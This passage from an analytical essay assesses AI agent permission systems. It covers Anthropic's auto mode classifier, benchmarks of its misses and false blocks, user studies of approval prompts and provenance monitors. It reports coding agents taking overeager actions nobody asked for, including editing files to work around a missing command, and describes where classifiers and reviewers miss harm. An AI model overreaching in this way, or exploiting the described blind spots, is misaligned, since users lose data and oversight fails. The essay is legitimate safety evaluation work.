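| Filter and reasoning step | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% | 0.17 | 208 |

The reasoning step removes most of the false blocks but lets more overeager actions through. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them overeager. The fast filter alone would block 93 of the overeager actions and about 8,500 harmless ones, so about 99% of its blocks would be mistakes. With the reasoning step, the classifier would block 83 overeager actions and about 400 harmless ones. The fast filter alone would wrongly stop about one action in 12, which would probably drive many users back to bypassing permissions.

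By these figures, an approval from the classifier is slightly more informative than one from the attentive reviewer in the first section, whose approvals had a ratio of 0.21. But the 17% is only nine of 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The figures also describe an early version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the default is now Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's documentation.

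### Harms that nobody noticed

The 52 overeager actions in the test came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. If an employee approved a harmful action and nobody noticed the harm, the action couldn't enter the test, so the test under-represents the mistakes that rubber-stamping produces.

Testing a classifier only on the overeager actions people noticed could make it look much better than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude takes 100 overeager actions whose danger is easy to see and 100 whose danger is hidden. People notice 40 of the visible ones and 5 of the hidden ones, and these 45 become the test set. A classifier that catches 90% of visible dangers and 30% of hidden ones would catch 83% of the test set, the same as Anthropic's result, but only 60% of all 200 actions.

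The bias could be in the opposite direction if the classifier is good at spotting things people overlook, such as a dangerous line in the middle of a long script. But in Anthropic's experiment, paid testers were less likely to refuse the commands the classifier missed than the ones it caught, which suggests that people and the classifier overlook some of the same things.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found far more misses. It gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, in which the purpose was clear but the request didn't specify exactly what Claude could change. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. For example, when Claude couldn't find the expected command for a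 cleanup, it often edited the underlying files to get the same effect. Even among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that an action was acceptable.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17% miss rate. Their result shows that the miss rate depends heavily on what the user asked for.

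### Limits that the user never stated

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* offers an explanation for many of these misses. It used the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Together, the three agents proposed 143 actions that were out of bounds according to the benchmark's answer key. In 132 of these, the rule the action broke appeared nowhere in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask for old files to be deleted without saying that colleagues' files were off limits.

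The researchers then added the missing limits to each request, such as "only files owned by alex", and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the study's rounded rates.

| Checker | Misses and false blocks, original request | LR of an approval | Misses and false blocks, limits stated | LR of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% and 42% | 1.16 | 8% and 2% | 0.08 |
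| Codex | 92% and 10% | 1.02 | 20–26% and 3% | 0.21–0.27 |
| Qwen Code | 80% and 29% | 1.13 | 20% and 2% | 0.20 |

With the original requests, an approval from any of these checkers was about as informative as a rubber stamp. Once the limits were written down, approvals became informative and the checkers blocked fewer legitimate actions. The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs when they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated.

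Using a stronger model didn't have the same effect. Codex and Qwen Code missed about as much as before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the second-stage questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

These results are a best case for written limits, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key. Real users would forget some or state them badly. The checkers also didn't always enforce a limit they had recognised. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised and approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible.

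### The comparison from real sessions

Anthropic later compared flagged sessions from real use and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant at least 7, which means damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

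Anthropic didn't assign the modes at random, which could explain some of the gap. Also, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions its systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and 63 cases of serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and about 2,600 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Nothing published suggests a difference in flagging rates that large, but auto mode sessions run longer without interruption, so the systems may find more to flag in them.

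Using a model as the grader adds another uncertainty, because it may miss the same harms that the classifier let through, which would make auto mode seem safer than it is. People could check this by reading a random sample of sessions from both modes without knowing which mode each came from.

### Where the next labels will come from

As Anthropic describes it, the classifier is a general Claude model that follows a long written prompt, so the design doesn't require training it on users' approvals. But Anthropic still needs labelled examples to test it and decide which changes to the prompt help. Some of the 52 overeager actions came from employees' refusals. Auto mode is now the default inside Anthropic too, and employees can't refuse an action that runs without a request for approval. Anthropic wrote in March that it would keep adding real examples, but it didn't explain how it would find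 them.

The classifier's own decisions can't fill this gap. If a user tells Claude to go ahead after a block, the block may have been a mistake, or the user may have approved another prompt without reading it. Either way, the answer gives no information about the dangerous actions that the classifier allowed. Reports of damage cover only the harm that somebody noticed.

Deliberate attacks are a better source of labeled examples, because whoever writes one knows the right answer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. However, attacks written to cause harm may not resemble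 overeager attempts to help.

Careful reviews of a random sample of allowed actions would cover both kinds, but most of the sample would be harmless. Auto mode's two-stage design could make the reviews more efficient. By the March figures, the fast filter had flagged more than half of the missed overeager actions before the reasoning step allowed them. In the example with 100,000 actions, about one in 780 actions on which the two stages disagreed would be overeager, compared with about one in 14,000 of those that the filter passed. Reviewers could take most of their sample from the disagreements, as long as they included some of the other allowed actions and weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

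### Fewer prompts didn't produce better answers

A classifier can also pass doubtful requests to the user instead of blocking them, which should leave the user more attention for each one. Yan's study of 113 participants compared this design with having users approve every action and with having them write their own rules. It used a simulated day in which seven of the assistant's 18 actions were overreach.

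| | Person approved every action | Model allowed some and asked about the rest | Person's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts about overreach that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved each action, but after adjustment they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Under this design, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them because users had chosen "ask" instead of a firm rule and then said yes. For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked all the overreach without blocking anything the tasks needed, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

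Writing rules may have made people less careful afterwards, but the study can't establish this. People who set a "never" rule didn't see prompts for those actions, so the remaining prompts went disproportionately to people more willing to approve. This difference in who saw the prompts can't explain the overall result, though, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan also recruited some participants only for this group after random assignment had ended. Without them, the gap was 25.0 points, so they don't account for it.

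The automated review is more relevant to auto mode. The model let eight harmless actions run and asked about the other ten, which included all seven that overreached, so 70% of the prompts people saw were about bad requests. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 for those who saw all 18, but still approved 46.1% of the overreach. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven overreaching actions, but also three that the user wanted, including the ride to the airport.

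Yan's study doesn't contradict the intensive care trial, in which removing irrelevant alerts led to better prescribing. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes and had little time to get tired, so showing them fewer prompts could do little to reduce fatigue. They had also been told that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, a much milder message than a warning of danger. Still, the study shows that people who see few prompts, most of them about bad requests, can approve nearly half of the bad requests.

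### Prompts that show consequences

If a shorter queue doesn't improve the answers, a better prompt might. In the invoice study by Hossain and colleagues, the 80 volunteers approved 55.0% of bad requests with a conventional prompt but 24.2% with one organised around the consequence. For the file going to the auditor, the better prompt added four things:

- the user's original restriction, word for word ("summary totals only")
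- the exact tool, file and recipient
- a statement that the file was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass it to the auditor
- links to the recorded events behind that statement

The prompt didn't tell people whether the action broke the restriction. They had to compare the two themselves.

To write such a prompt, the software has to know where the file came from. A separate monitor records what the agent does and doesn't rely on the agent's own account. When the agent creates a file $z'$ from inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the monitor gives it the combined ancestry of all of them:

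$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i).$$

A report that the agent wrote after reading the invoice rows therefore stays linked to those rows, even if the agent copied none of them into the report. Keeping this link can raise unnecessary concerns, but it prevents the agent from hiding where data came from by copying it through several files.

People answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly with the new prompt, compared with 57.1% with the conventional one. But when a violation depended on several linked steps, they approved 7 of 30 bad requests, as many as with a plain log of the same events. One sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of steps. The prompt also creates a new risk, because a confident statement based on incomplete records could reassure people who would otherwise have looked further.

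Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor without any people. Of 120 bad requests, it correctly flagged 107, missed seven, and didn't have enough evidence to judge the other six. Of 120 good requests, it wrongly flagged five and couldn't judge two. If the software blocked everything the monitor flagged or couldn't judge, it would stop 94% of the bad requests and 6% of the good ones. People using the consequence prompt refused 76% of bad requests and 14% of good ones. The two tests used different requests, but the comparison suggests that much of the prompt's benefit comes from the monitor, and that people lose some of that benefit when they make the final decision.

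The monitor did well partly because it had complete records and a written restriction to check against. When some records were missing and the software blocked every uncertain case, agents completed only 76.7% of their legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with an explanation of what evidence is missing.

### Helping reviewers stay capable

Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies should put as much effort into supporting reviewers as into improving agents. They propose a long list of remedies drawn from research on automation and human judgement, but their position paper doesn't test them.

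One proposal is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, which should make them less likely to adopt it automatically. Yan's study provides some indirect evidence. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle eight situations, some of which matched actions that came up later. Those who then wrote rules received 56 prompts in total for actions they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, but stating a view in advance clearly doesn't commit people to it. Showing them their earlier answer on the prompt might work better, and would be easy to test.

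Batch review lets an agent finish a unit of work before a person examines all of it together. This interrupts people less and shows them how the actions relate, so someone might notice that the agent built the auditor's file from raw invoices. It suits changes that people can undo, but it comes too late for an email the agent has already sent. Auto mode relies on batch review for the edits it allows inside a project, though Anthropic hasn't measured how many harmful edits users catch this way.

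Breaks and rotation address fatigue and fading skills. Reviewers might alternate between supervising an agent and doing the same work themselves, so that they can still recognize mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend separating roles, so that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from its approval. A developer with three hours to deliver a feature has an obvious reason to approve. But an independent reviewer won't know what the developer meant by "clean up old branches" unless the developer wrote it down.

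Researchers have tested consequence prompts, standing rules and automated review on people supervising simulated agents. No known trial has tested breaks, rotation or separate roles on such people, although each has a plausible basis in other kinds of work. These measures also require time and staff, so they are more realistic for a company's production systems than for one developer at home.

### Should people still approve routine actions?

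Some large technology companies have stopped defending step-by-step approval. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine of Amazon's security division says that people who approve repeated actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". A Google Cloud executive describes a similar move towards security work that AI leads and people oversee. These companies sell AI services and benefit if customers let agents run with fewer interruptions, but the evidence from Anthropic's testers supports Brandwine's description.

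Amazon's alternative is to hold the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does. Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record for whom it acted. Fixed rules also prohibit destructive actions and limit what each agent can reach. Responsibility gives people a reason to set an agent up carefully, but it doesn't by itself stop a bad action. According to the same article, IBM warns that keeping a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", in which a person's click mainly shifts the blame.

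Mitchell and colleagues accept that current approval prompts work badly but draw a different conclusion. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away routine work and leaves people with the rare, difficult cases that the routine work would have prepared them for. A developer who hasn't read a command for three months may be a poor judge of the one the classifier can't settle. They answer those who expect people to adapt by arguing that agents are changing too quickly, and that authorising a series of actions is much harder than judging a page of search results.

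Each argument is convincing about a different task. There is a strong case for using a classifier to recognise a dangerous command in a long series of harmless ones, because it doesn't get tired and ordinary users were already missing most such commands. Keeping the routine prompts as practice for reviewers makes little sense if people practise clicking "yes". Exercises with planted errors, or regular work without an agent, would train them better.

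People have an advantage over a classifier when the answer depends on something only they know. No classifier can work out from "delete the old files" that a colleague still needs some of them. The user could settle this in a few seconds at the start, and the study of written limits suggests that the answer would help both the agent and its checker. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This is questionable because, although it reduces interruptions, it may also remove the questions that users are best able to answer.

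In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could not inspect or control. The proposals varied more, but none combined low effort for users with precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement.

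Limiting what an agent can reach reduces the need for a good reviewer, whether human or classifier. The developer Simon Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running the tests. The download tool is malicious and steals the user's data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and prefers to run agents where they have no access to anything that could do serious harm. Anthropic offers such an isolated environment, called a sandbox, but notes that users must configure it for each new capability.

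Even Anthropic doesn't recommend relying on the classifier for everything. In March, it said auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and it kept similar advice when it made auto mode the default in August. A user can review high-stakes actions without returning to constant prompts by writing explicit "ask" rules for them, since auto mode still asks about any action those rules cover.

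The value of Anthropic's advice depends on how people review the actions. If the classifier misses 17% of overeager actions and reviewers refuse 5% of those, as testers did with the commands it had missed, about 16% of overeager actions still get through. If reviewers instead catch 76% of the missed actions, as people did with the consequence prompt, only about 4% get through. The 76% rate may not hold for the actions that are hardest for a classifier to detect, but a team that follows the advice should at least show reviewers the original instructions and the full effect of the change, and give them enough time to refuse it.
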